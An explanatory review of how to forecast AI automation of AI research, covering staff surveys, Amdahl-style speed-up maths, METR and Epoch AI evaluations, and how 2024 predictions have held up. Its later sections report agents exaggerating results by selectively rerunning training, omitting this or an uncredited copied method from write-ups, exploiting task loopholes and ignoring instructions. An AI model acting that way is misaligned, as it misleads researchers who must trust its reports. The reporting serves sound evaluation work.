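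For more recent models, Anthropic has combined its own judgement with outside testing. In June 2026, it judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers at AI research and reported that METR's tests were consistent with this. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of its team that follows internal AI R&D. METR also ran a few tests of its own. An interview with someone whose job is to follow the subject may be more informative than a quick poll, but it is still one employee's account of their own company.

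METR (2026) also used a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher to assess Mythos 5.2. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D, but was uncertain. METR made these observations in September, before finishing its much larger assessment of Anthropic, and refers readers to that assessment for a fuller picture. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes Anthropic's conclusion that the model did not reach the company's threshold for automated research, citing METR's estimate that AI research at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of about 1.9.

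### Better questions and independent records

Some problems with these surveys are easy to fix. METR recommends neutral wording, an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also wants companies to report what access respondents had to the model and for how long. After a survey, Anthropic could contact all respondents or a random sample of them, so that it is equally likely to discover misunderstandings in either direction.

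An interviewer can pin down what someone means better than a form can. If a researcher claims to be four times as productive, the interviewer can ask what they delivered last month, which parts they would have attempted without AI, and what their team would have lost without those parts. The interviewer can also ask to see the work. METR learned the most about the tenfold claims when it could look at the results.

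METR also suggests asking managers, or people who study productivity, about employees' gains because they are closer to decisions about what AI tools are worth, but it hasn't tested whether their answers are more accurate. Managers see what the whole team delivers, but they may not see the time a researcher spends repairing an agent's code, and they may want to defend the AI budget. Greenblatt would give most weight to employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about forecasting, even if they aren't typical, and would prefer that an outside group question them. The low answers from METR's staff suggest that such people might give quite different figures from others. A survey could test this by telling a random half of respondents about the 2025 trial before asking them anything.

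Time logs avoid one source of error, since people only have to record what they did. But a log of work done with AI doesn't show how long the work would have taken without it, and agents running in the background make it harder to tell how much time someone spent on each task. Screen recordings would show when someone switches between an agent and other work, but they are laborious to analyze. METR labelled 143 hours of recordings, which covered only 29% of the time the developers in its study worked. An AI company also might not want outsiders to record its researchers' screens.

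Companies also have records of output. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, all of Kwa's models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. The assumption that the code was as concise is doubtful, because developers using AI in the first trial wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, and still finished later. If the same were true at Anthropic, eight times as much code would represent only about 5.4 times as much work.

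Randomized trials would still be the best check, but they need a new design. METR is considering short, intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade people to work without AI for a few days. It could also give everyone the same tasks, which would stop developers from holding back the tasks where AI helps most, but they would no longer be doing their own work. Another option is to have each person use AI for all tasks or none. That prevents people from choosing tasks to suit the rules, but even more of AI's keenest users would refuse to take part.

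METR has also proposed a survey in which people's answers have real consequences. The median respondent to its existing survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but the question was hypothetical. METR suggests that a future survey ask how much compensation people would want for losing the tools, and then actually take the tools away from some respondents. Employees might still misjudge what the tools are worth, because most of the value of their work goes to their employer, so METR would ask employers too.

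## How can interview answers be turned into a forecast?

P4 told Owen that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of P4's time. That answer doesn't include a date, and it concerns one person's hours, not the pace of AI progress. To turn such answers into a forecast, someone has to list the tasks of AI research and the time each one takes, estimate how much of that time AI could save, work out how much faster research would go, and estimate when AI will be able to save that time.

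### Listing the tasks

Owen sorted the participants' work into eight tasks. Epoch AI's list, published in June 2026, has more than sixty tasks in six categories. Three researchers compiled it by reviewing the literature and brainstorming. Where Owen has a single entry for monitoring training runs, Epoch AI has several, such as noticing problems during a run and getting the run back on track. The researchers split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. This is a good rule for forecasting, because a single date for "debugging" would cover both a missing bracket and a bug that produces plausible but wrong results.

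They also rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for instance with looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result |
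| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI hopes that an improved version could show a trend over time, such as the share of tasks that AI has automated. But that share can differ from the share of researchers' time saved. If AI fully automated thirty of sixty tasks, and those thirty took up only 10% of researchers' time, researchers would save five hours in a fifty-hour week.

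The ratings are also the three researchers' own, and Epoch AI calls them quite subjective. A more basic problem is that the list describes how people do research today. AI systems may not need to write a memo summarizing their findings if they can share information another way, and they may improve AI by methods unlike anything people do now. Interviews can't fix that, but they can supply the missing data on how researchers spend their hours. An interviewer could ask participants to divide last week's work among the entries on the list and to name anything the list leaves out.

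### From hours to a speed-up

Here is an invented fifty-hour week for one researcher:

| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 15 | 3 |
| Debugging | 10 | 6 |
| Monitoring runs | 5 | 1 |
| Planning, interpreting results and talking to colleagues | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | **50** | **30** |

The hours with AI include the time the researcher spends instructing the agent and checking its work.

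The researcher now does the same work 50/30 = 1.67 times as fast. AI affects 30 of the original 50 hours, a share *f* of 60%, and reduces them to 10, which makes that share *s* = 3 times as fast. The general formula is

> speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where 1 − *f* is the part of the work that AI doesn't affect and *f*/*s* is what remains of the part it does. For this researcher, that gives 1 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 1.67. With an infinitely fast agent, *f*/*s* would be zero and the speed-up would be 1/0.4 = 2.5. P4's 60% therefore implies a speed-up of at most 2.5, however good the agent is.

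This is the formula behind Amdahl's law, one of the four pictures of automation from CSET's workshop. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to work with AI agents. The part of a project that needs new human thinking limits how much faster the whole project can go, because adding agents doesn't speed up that part.

The limit is severe when AI affects only a small share of the work. If *f* is 20%, the speed-up can't exceed 1.25. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which discusses AI in hardware design, gives an example in which making a fifth of a project 20 times faster makes the whole project only 1.235 times faster.

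| Share of time affected (*f*) | 3 times faster | 20 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 6.90 | 10.00 |

An agent that makes 90% of the work three times faster saves as much time as one that does 60% of it instantly. An interviewer with limited time should therefore first find out which tasks AI would leave untouched. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its model of AI progress, where better technology raises both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Only an increase in the share of tasks raises the limit in the table.

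When forecasters combine several tasks, it is safer to add up the hours than to average the speed-ups, which can easily give the wrong total. In the invented week, AI makes coding and monitoring 5 times faster and debugging 1.67 times faster, an average of 3.9 across the three tasks. Using 3.9 as *s* in the formula gives a total speed-up of 1.8, which is too high. The correct *s* is 3, because the 30 affected hours shrink to 10.

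The formula also implies that AI must affect at least 1 − 1/*S* of the work to speed up that same work by a factor of *S*. If Anthropic's staff really did their old work four times as fast with Mythos Preview, AI must have affected at least 75% of it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Greenblatt's much lower estimate as around 1.6, which requires only 37.5%. If someone reports a fourfold gain, an interviewer could ask which three quarters of last year's work AI now helps with. If the person can't say, the figure probably includes work they wouldn't have done before.

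The formula is not much help if AI can do everything, because no human work is left to set a limit. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* covers that case by estimating how much faster software would improve as the number and quality of AI researchers grow. It assumes that compute keeps growing at a constant exponential rate after automation.

### Why hours saved are not progress gained

The formula treats research as a series of tasks that a person does one after another, but much of a project's duration is waiting. A training run can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). If a team spends two months preparing a three-month run and AI halves the preparation time, the project takes four months instead of five. The project is then only 1.25 times as fast, even though the team did its own work twice as fast.

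Review can remove even that gain. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that a faster generator may save no time if its output was already waiting for a mandatory review. A team that approves experiments every Thursday gains nothing when an agent finishes the code on Monday instead of Wednesday. Forecasters therefore need to know which tasks have to wait for which others, and they can't learn this from Owen's question about time saved.

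Compute limits progress too, as most of Forethought's five participants stressed. Suppose, for illustration, that progress grows with the square root of research labour when compute stays the same. The researcher who works 1.67 times as fast then contributes only 1.29 times as much progress, and even an infinitely fast agent would raise that only to 1.58. To double the pace of progress, researchers would have to work four times as fast, so AI would have to affect at least 75% of their work, which is more than P4's 60%.

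Nobody knows the right relationship. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, better software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether it does, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. The same paper cites estimates that, after full automation and without other bottlenecks, AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Those estimates don't apply to P4's agent, which would leave 40% of the work to a person.

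Researchers will also change what they do. Someone who finishes a fifty-hour week's work in thirty hours will probably spend the other twenty on something else. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Gustafson's law, the observation that people use extra computing power to take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. Researchers might likewise run more routine experiments without coming up with more new ideas.

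Kwa shows how much the change in tasks can matter. Two quite different situations could explain why Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day. In the first, researchers need coding and other work in fairly fixed proportions. AI makes coding at least 23 times faster, but they produce only eight times as much code because they move much of their time to other tasks and spend about a third as long on coding as before, or less. In the second, more code can easily make up for less of everything else. AI speeds up coding by much less, but researchers spend almost all their time on it because it has become their most productive task. A forecaster who knew only the amount of code couldn't tell which had happened without asking researchers how their week had changed. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in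 productivity.

Forecasters also have to base *f* on hours from before the change. In the invented week, the affected tasks take up 60% of the time at first but only a third afterwards (10 hours out of 30). Someone who interviewed the researcher afterwards and used a third as *f* would badly underestimate what AI had already done. The later figure is useful only for predicting what further improvements could add. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Some of that may be work that nobody would have done by hand, so a forecaster can't simply use 26% as *f*.

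Finally, some hours of work contribute more to progress than others. A team that could run three experiments a week presumably chose the three most promising. If AI lets it run five, the extra two are those it would previously have skipped, and it will probably learn less from them. The gain could also be larger than expected from the hours alone, for example if one of the extra experiments shows early on that the whole project won't work.

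### Adding a date

Owen's participants said what would follow if an agent passed a test, so a forecaster still needs the chance that an agent will pass it by a given date. The forecaster can combine the two using the law of total probability. If there are several possible dates for the pass, the forecaster multiplies the probability of each date by the chance of the outcome given that date, and adds up the results.

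Suppose the test is a set of month-long research projects, and the outcome is that AI progress runs at twice its present pace by the end of 2030. All the numbers here are invented:

| When an agent first passes | Optimist: chance of this | Optimist: chance of doubling if so | Pessimist: chance of this | Pessimist: chance of doubling if so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 50% | 70% | 10% | 30% |
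| In 2028 or 2029 | 30% | 40% | 30% | 15% |
| Later or never | 20% | 5% | 60% | 5% |

The chance of doubling falls with a later pass because less time remains for the agent to have an effect. The overall forecasts are

> optimist: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 48%
>
> pessimist: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 10.5%

The optimist and the pessimist disagree about when an agent will pass and about how much difference that would make. If an agent passes by the end of 2027, as the optimist expects, the optimist will put the chance of doubling at 70% and the pessimist at 30%, so the gap between them will grow slightly, from 37.5 to 40 percentage points. If no agent passes by then, their forecasts will fall to 26% and about 8%, and the gap will halve.

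After an early pass, the pace of research over the following year would help distinguish the optimist's view from the pessimist's. The forecaster could ask both in advance how likely it is that, a year after the pass, company records will show projects finishing no faster than before. Suppose the optimist answers 20% and the pessimist 60%. That outcome would then be three times as likely on the pessimist's view as on the optimist's.

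A forecaster would do better to judge each person's predictions about dates and usefulness separately. The early pass was five times as likely on the optimist's view as on the pessimist's, while the lack of faster projects was three times as likely on the pessimist's. Combining these results would favour the optimist by five to three, even though the pessimist predicted usefulness better. It would be more accurate to trust the optimist more about when AI will pass the next test, and the pessimist more about what will follow.

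Dates are hard to forecast. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best AI system to reach 33% on a benchmark of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems. The median forecast was about five years too late on a precisely defined question, so a researcher's guess about a vaguer question needs a very wide range.

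An alternative is to extrapolate from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that agents can complete. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and perhaps faster recently. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI R&D projects by mid-2028.

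The forecast date depends on what success rate counts as passing. Around the beginning of 2026, a leading model could complete tasks of nearly five hours 50% of the time, but the most advanced model reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 70 minutes. If task length doubles every seven months, going from 70 minutes to five hours takes about 15 months. A question worded only as "if AI could do this" therefore leaves the date uncertain by more than a year, and the interviewer could remove much of that uncertainty by specifying a success rate.

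The forecast also depends on the choice of model. The *AI 2027* forecasters rebuilt their model later in 2025, and their median date for the full automation of coding moved by roughly three to five years. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the shift came mainly from better modelling of AI R&D automation, and changes to the model affected the forecasters' views more than new evidence did. A forecaster should therefore publish results under several sets of assumptions, for instance with and without the square-root rule for compute.

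### METR's pilot forecast

The pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, published by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, followed much of this procedure. Participants estimated the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast, first unconditionally and then assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability in AI R&D by 2027.

METR defined "three times as fast" in terms of *effective compute*, which combines larger computers with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The forecasters had to say whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

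This requires much more than tripling the yearly growth factor. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year (a round number for illustration), six years of growth would multiply it by a million. Matching that in two years would take thousandfold growth each year. The whole two-year period also has to end before 2029, so an acceleration that began in the middle of 2028 would count only if it were large enough to make up for the slower months before it.

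The superforecasters and the experts both thought that improvements made after a model's main training were the most likely source of an acceleration, and that much faster growth in physical compute was unlikely. When they assumed that AI outperformed people on month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, but the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%.

By the law of total probability, a superforecaster who says 8% unconditionally and 18% if the condition is met can't think the condition more than 44% likely, because 0.44 × 18% already makes 8%. An expert who says 20% and 20.5% must either be almost certain that AI will meet the condition or think that it makes little difference. For example, an expert with those answers who would say 10% if AI failed to meet the condition must put the chance of success at about 95%. These calculations apply to individuals, but the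 published figures are group medians, which may come from different people. METR would need each participant's own answers to test this explanation.

The groups disagreed more about a condition that required judgement. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The groups disagreed even more about how an acceleration would affect society. METR asked about four extreme events, such as global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The groups still disagreed when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration. Their explanations suggest that one reason is that the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply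 human-level general AI, while the superforecasters were split on this.

METR invited people with experience in technical research or in forecasting AI progress, so its experts were not a sample of AI researchers either. One of the eight had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant field, and three others had done machine learning research. They may know less than Owen's participants about debugging a training run, though all had some experience with forecasting AI. METR also found signs that participants had understood some of the definitions differently, despite the effort that went into them. Short interviews before the survey could have caught some of these misunderstandings.

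### Replacing assumptions with measurements

Sarma and colleagues use Owen's interviews as evidence on how fast AI will improve once it reaches human level. They cite Owen's finding that AI was partially automating time-consuming engineering work, then question such evidence in two ways.

Sarma and colleagues' first doubt is that most of this evidence is self-reported by researchers at leading companies, who have reasons to emphasize AI's contribution. This is a fair criticism of staff polls, but it fits Owen's study less well, since only three of the eight participants came from large AI companies and two of the eight were distinctly pessimistic. It also doesn't apply to METR's measurements of task length, which Sarma and colleagues cite in the same passage.

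A more serious doubt for a forecaster is that AI progress may not speed up even if AI does speed up research work, because the extra work may be needed just to keep the present pace. If the next advance takes 1.67 times as much research as the last, a team that works 1.67 times as fast will take just as long to make it. Interviewers seldom ask about this, but they could ask how much more work a typical improvement takes than it did two years ago.

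The RAND review contains no new data, and language models wrote most of its text under the direction of researchers, who checked it. Its main recommendation on this point is still sensible. AI companies hold the best evidence, such as productivity figures and records of code changes, and the review suggests they could share it with regulators or independent evaluators.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 measurements that companies, governments and outside groups could collect. Seven of them would help most with the forecast described here:

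| Measurement | What it would tell a forecaster | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on tests of research tasks | When AI can do the work | Tests leave out unclear goals and coordination between projects |
| Researchers' time, recorded by software | The share of time spent on each task | Misses thinking away from the screen |
| Staff reports of time saved, by task | How much faster each task gets | People may stop counting a task once AI has taken it over |
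| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | How fast AI is progressing | Doesn't show whether the best possible score is rising |
| How a company divides its compute | Whether agents are using more of it | Companies treat this as highly sensitive |
| Compute as a share of R&D spending | Whether spending is moving from people to AI | Also rises when training runs get bigger |
| Number of researchers and their performance | Whether AI is replacing people | Staff numbers may stay high until automation is complete |

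The other seven mostly concern supervision, such as how often AI-written work has defects and which actions AI may take without approval. They also matter for the forecast, because a company that must check more of AI's work will gain less from it.

Forecasters could check several of these figures against one another. If staff said that AI had doubled their speed, but time records showed that they spent most of the week reviewing its output and the compute needed for a given score was falling no faster than before, a forecaster would have good reason to doubt that research had sped up much. But companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation for fear of regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest having outside organizations run the staff surveys and check the results.

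Most of these measurements also show automation only after it has happened, and a small change in them can matter a great deal when nearly all the work is automated. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company that has automated nearly everything except setting the direction of research. A five-point increase looks the same anywhere on a chart of the share of work automated, but by the speed-up formula, going from 50% to 55% raises the maximum speed-up from 2 to 2.2, while going from 90% to 95% raises it from 10 to 20.

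## Have the researchers' predictions held up?

Owen's participants were looking five years ahead in 2024, and only about half of that time had passed by December 2026. A prediction that AI would be able to do something by 2029 may already have come true but can't have failed yet, and the reverse holds for a prediction that AI would not be able to do something by then. Counting the successes so far therefore makes the optimists look better than they may look in 2029.

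### Agents that work from plain instructions

The two most optimistic participants expected agents to write code and run experiments from a researcher's description in ordinary language. This prediction came true more than two years before the forecast period ended. AISI reported in November 2026 that agents at AI companies do both, and that in some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help.

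P7, one of the two, thought that such a model might also manage the next training run. This prediction is still unresolved. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but checking a run is only part of managing it.

The four somewhat optimistic participants expected better assistants but little full automation. Their expectation that AI would mostly assist is out of date, since researchers now hand over whole experiments to it. Their prediction that few tasks would become *fully* automated is still open. OpenAI's agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), and the company describes people as still central to AI development. The two pessimists expected only a modest effect on research. The effect has probably been larger than that, if METR is right that progress at Anthropic is now roughly twice as fast, mostly because of AI.

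P1's ceiling of 20 to 50% is harder to score because Owen's executive summary applies it to one participant's productivity in general, whereas P1 was speaking only of AI that assists a person. The broader version is probably wrong by now, since technical workers METR surveyed in early 2026 typically reported that AI raised the value of their work by 40 to 100%, although such reports tend to be too high. P1's own version is too vague to score. Many researchers now use AI both as an assistant and as an agent, and the surveys don't separate the two.

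### From a single bug to a whole project

The tests that Owen showed participants covered one experiment and one bug. RE-Bench, released soon afterwards, has seven research engineering problems, which 61 human experts attempted under the same conditions as the agents. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) write in *TasteVal* that agents now approach the cost-effectiveness of expert researchers on optimization tasks similar to those at leading companies. In July, METR (2026) proposed a new way to summarize an agent's optimization ability, which evaluators can also apply to RE-Bench.

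P5 had wanted to grade an experiment in about 15 steps, and other evaluators took up a similar idea. OpenAI's researchers built a test in which agents replicate 20 machine learning papers, and divided the work into 8,316 outcomes that they could grade separately. Grading a single attempt can take a human expert tens of hours, so OpenAI also tried using AI to grade.

METR's estimates of task length have also become hard to use, because those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are very uncertain. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, for R&D World, that one estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR had discarded some results, which left it without data for several of the longest tasks, and it did not consider any of its figures for the model robust. A company researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues in 2025 had implied that AI would reach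 40-hour tasks by spring 2027. At face value, the 71-hour estimate means that AI reached them almost a year early, but the low end of the interval is far short of 40 hours.

Evaluators have since moved on to tests in which agents do research from beginning to end. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with an idea, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major conference. This shows that AI can complete the whole process, but the workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so passing review is only weak evidence that the ideas are good.

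Models have done worse on harder tests. *FrontierML*, from the company Synthetic Sciences, gives agents 12 hours and access to high-end Nvidia chips for each of 25 research challenges, and the agents have to devise their own experiments and measures of success. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported in November 2026 that all five models tested fell below the target.

### Rediscovering a training method

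David Owen returned to the subject in October 2026 with a more direct test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which an agent tries to invent a technique as good as one that human researchers have recently published and the agent has never seen. Owen and Bye chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) as the technique to match. SDPO is a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

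Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one graphics chip), no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat. The agents had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments, analyze the results, and keep going until they succeeded or gave up.

Neither came close to SDPO. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the terms of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

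Both agents also exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of ten runs will usually look better than the average even if the method is useless. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but either way a person has to check every result.

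Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so Epoch AI could use them to test whether AI can implement such a method, but no longer whether it can invent one. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but didn't mention SDPO when presenting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several negative results and gave up. Fable 5 did not match the original score even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

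InnovationEval has so far covered only one technique, and the 15% result might have been 0% or 100% with another. The comparison is also tough on the agents. Researchers published SDPO because it worked, and nobody knows how many human teams would find something equally good if they started from the same method with the same 3,000 GPU-hours. A fairer comparison would give several human teams that task. Evaluators also need a new technique each time a model has learned about the old one. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with other techniques.

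### Are ideas harder to automate than execution?

All eight participants expected AI to automate implementation before hypothesis creation. In InnovationEval, models that already had the idea still fell short, which suggests that ideas may not be the only difficulty. But Astra, which knew the method, did best, so having the idea seems to have helped.

Fable 5.1's failure also shows how hard it is to separate the two. It stopped working on a method that humans had shown to work, because its experiments came out negative. P5 had warned in 2024 that such failures are hard to interpret. A coding mistake may have caused the negative results, but giving up was a mistake in interpreting them. Owen had rated analyzing results as harder to automate.

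Another test fits the participants' expectations better. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* introduces "shadow evaluations", in which an agent tries to answer the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the agent's work. Agents spent six days and thousands of dollars of compute on each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question.

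AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that the agents went wrong by dropping their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changing their approach after that. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later criticized, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats to their existing findings.

Before the experiment, two thirds of the coauthors surveyed thought that a lack of better software around the models could explain a failure. However, R&D World reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra made nearly all the same mistakes when the team repeated one experiment with different software. The coauthors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgement or had become stuck on their first approach. The result is suggestive at best, because it covers only two papers and the graders, who had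 spent months on the same questions, may have preferred their own approaches.

Jaffe and Sherburn reached a very different result by separating the design of experiments from the coding. In their test, the model under evaluation describes experiments and interprets the results, while a second agent, the same one in every run, writes and runs the code. In each of eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data, the model tries to get the highest score it can with 40 hours' use of a single chip. At least two human experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and limits, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

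Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute than the human standard to reach the same score. If the best expert needed all 40 hours, Opus 5.5 would typically need about 17. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead may be small. The estimate covers seven of the tasks, because the model refused one. The model's average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

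The apparent pace of progress on the test also depends heavily on the measure. Since December 2025, the best models' compute advantage, which reflects how quickly they reach a given result, has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if the faster trend continued and applied to real AI research, the AI Futures Model's median date for superintelligence would move from mid-2030 to late 2028.

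Opus 5.5 was given the research problem and got quick, clear feedback as a score. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide what would count as progress. The participants' distinction between ideas and execution may therefore matter less than whether an agent can quickly find out if it is right. This would explain why AI is good at designing experiments in one test and bad at research in another.

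With that qualification, Owen's ratings of the eight tasks compare with the evidence as follows:

| Task | Owen's rating | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Harder | People still set research priorities | Still open |
| Detailed planning | Unclear | A model beat experts at designing experiments with quick feedback | Too vague to score |
| Prototype engineering | Easier | Agents did all the engineering in two research projects | Borne out |
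| Performance engineering | Unclear | OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks | Too vague to score |
| Debugging | Easier | Agents repair research infrastructure | Borne out, at least for ordinary faults |
| Organizing distributed training | Unclear | Little direct evidence | Too vague to score |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks | Borne out |
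| Analyzing results | Harder | People still judge results, and agents have exaggerated theirs | Still open |

All three tasks that Owen rated as easier have turned out to be easier. The order of the others is uncertain, partly because a rating of "unclear" can't be proved wrong. Two participants also picked out creating and curating data as promising, and they were right, as Owen and Bye list dataset creation among the things AI can already do.

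### The five obstacles

Participants disagreed about whether *reliability* would improve substantially by 2029, and the question is still open. Agents finish far more work than they did in 2024, but they still misreport their results. P5 worried that an agent would report failure when the method was sound. The agents in InnovationEval instead claimed success for useless methods, which is worse because it gives the researcher no reason to look further. Such behaviour is not universal, as Jaffe and Sherburn's auditing agent found no forbidden shortcuts in the official submissions of the strongest current models.

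*Open-ended planning* has improved substantially, as two of the four participants who raised it expected. Opus 5.5 did better than the experts at finding its own way to raise a score, so P6's example no longer holds. Planning is still an obstacle in research without a fixed score. In *InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 research tasks, models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 did fairly well when the work was mostly coding, but they were impatient, managed resources poorly and relied too much on familiar templates. The later agents in the shadow evaluations still had trouble changing their approach.

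P2's doubts about *long-context reasoning* are too vague to score, because P2 didn't say how a model would show that it can use a whole code repository well. An agent that completes six days of engineering must be keeping track of a lot of information, but the agents in the shadow evaluations ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

Neither of the two participants who mentioned *deep reasoning* expected AI to improve substantially at it, but it since has. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that by August 2026 the discovery of mathematical results had accelerated somewhat and the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply, while the discovery of better optimizations had not accelerated dramatically. This suggests that mathematics, software engineering and AI research can advance separately, although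 P1 expected a single ability to enable progress in all three. However, METR counted only public discoveries, and AI companies have much more reason to hide a better training method than a mathematical proof. P1's example, designing an abstraction that suits both researchers and chips, is still open.

The general prediction that AI would not get much better at *novelty* has also not held up. METR notes that language models have made new discoveries in many fields. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a small example from AI research, an attempt to beat the human speed record for training a model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record of 1.98 seconds, but Fable introduced a way of shrinking the images and cut the time to 1.828 seconds. Fable also exploited loopholes in the task, and people had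 to do a lot of regrading to find the real improvement.

A 7.6% gain in a well-studied contest is a much smaller achievement than inventing SDPO, and no model in InnovationEval has made an equivalent invention. P6's version of the obstacle, finding methods that work only on very large models, is even harder to test. Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, for instance, run on a single chip. An agent could do well on every test described here and still be unable to find such methods.

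Participants had also worried that agents would cost too much. Cost has not stopped companies from using them. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents. It is unclear whether laboratories would spend that much on agents if it meant running fewer experiments. InnovationEval gives some support to P8's argument that researchers need to write their own code, because a person who had written the code would have known about the reruns.

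### How experts have done elsewhere

Six of Owen's eight participants expected AI mostly to assist people, but within about two years agents were doing more than that. Other experts have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. The biosecurity experts who expected AI to match top virologists after 2030 gave that answer when AI had already done so, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a date about five years too late for a programming benchmark.

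Energy researchers have a longer forecasting record, and it shows a similar pattern. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050* (Wiser et al., 2021) found that wind power had become cheaper much faster than experts predicted in 2015. By 2020, experts expected costs in 2050 to be half what the 2015 group had forecast. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng et al., 2021) compared past forecasts for six technologies with actual costs in 2019. Simple extrapolations of past trends did better than the experts, and their ranges contained the actual cost much more often. But both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology.

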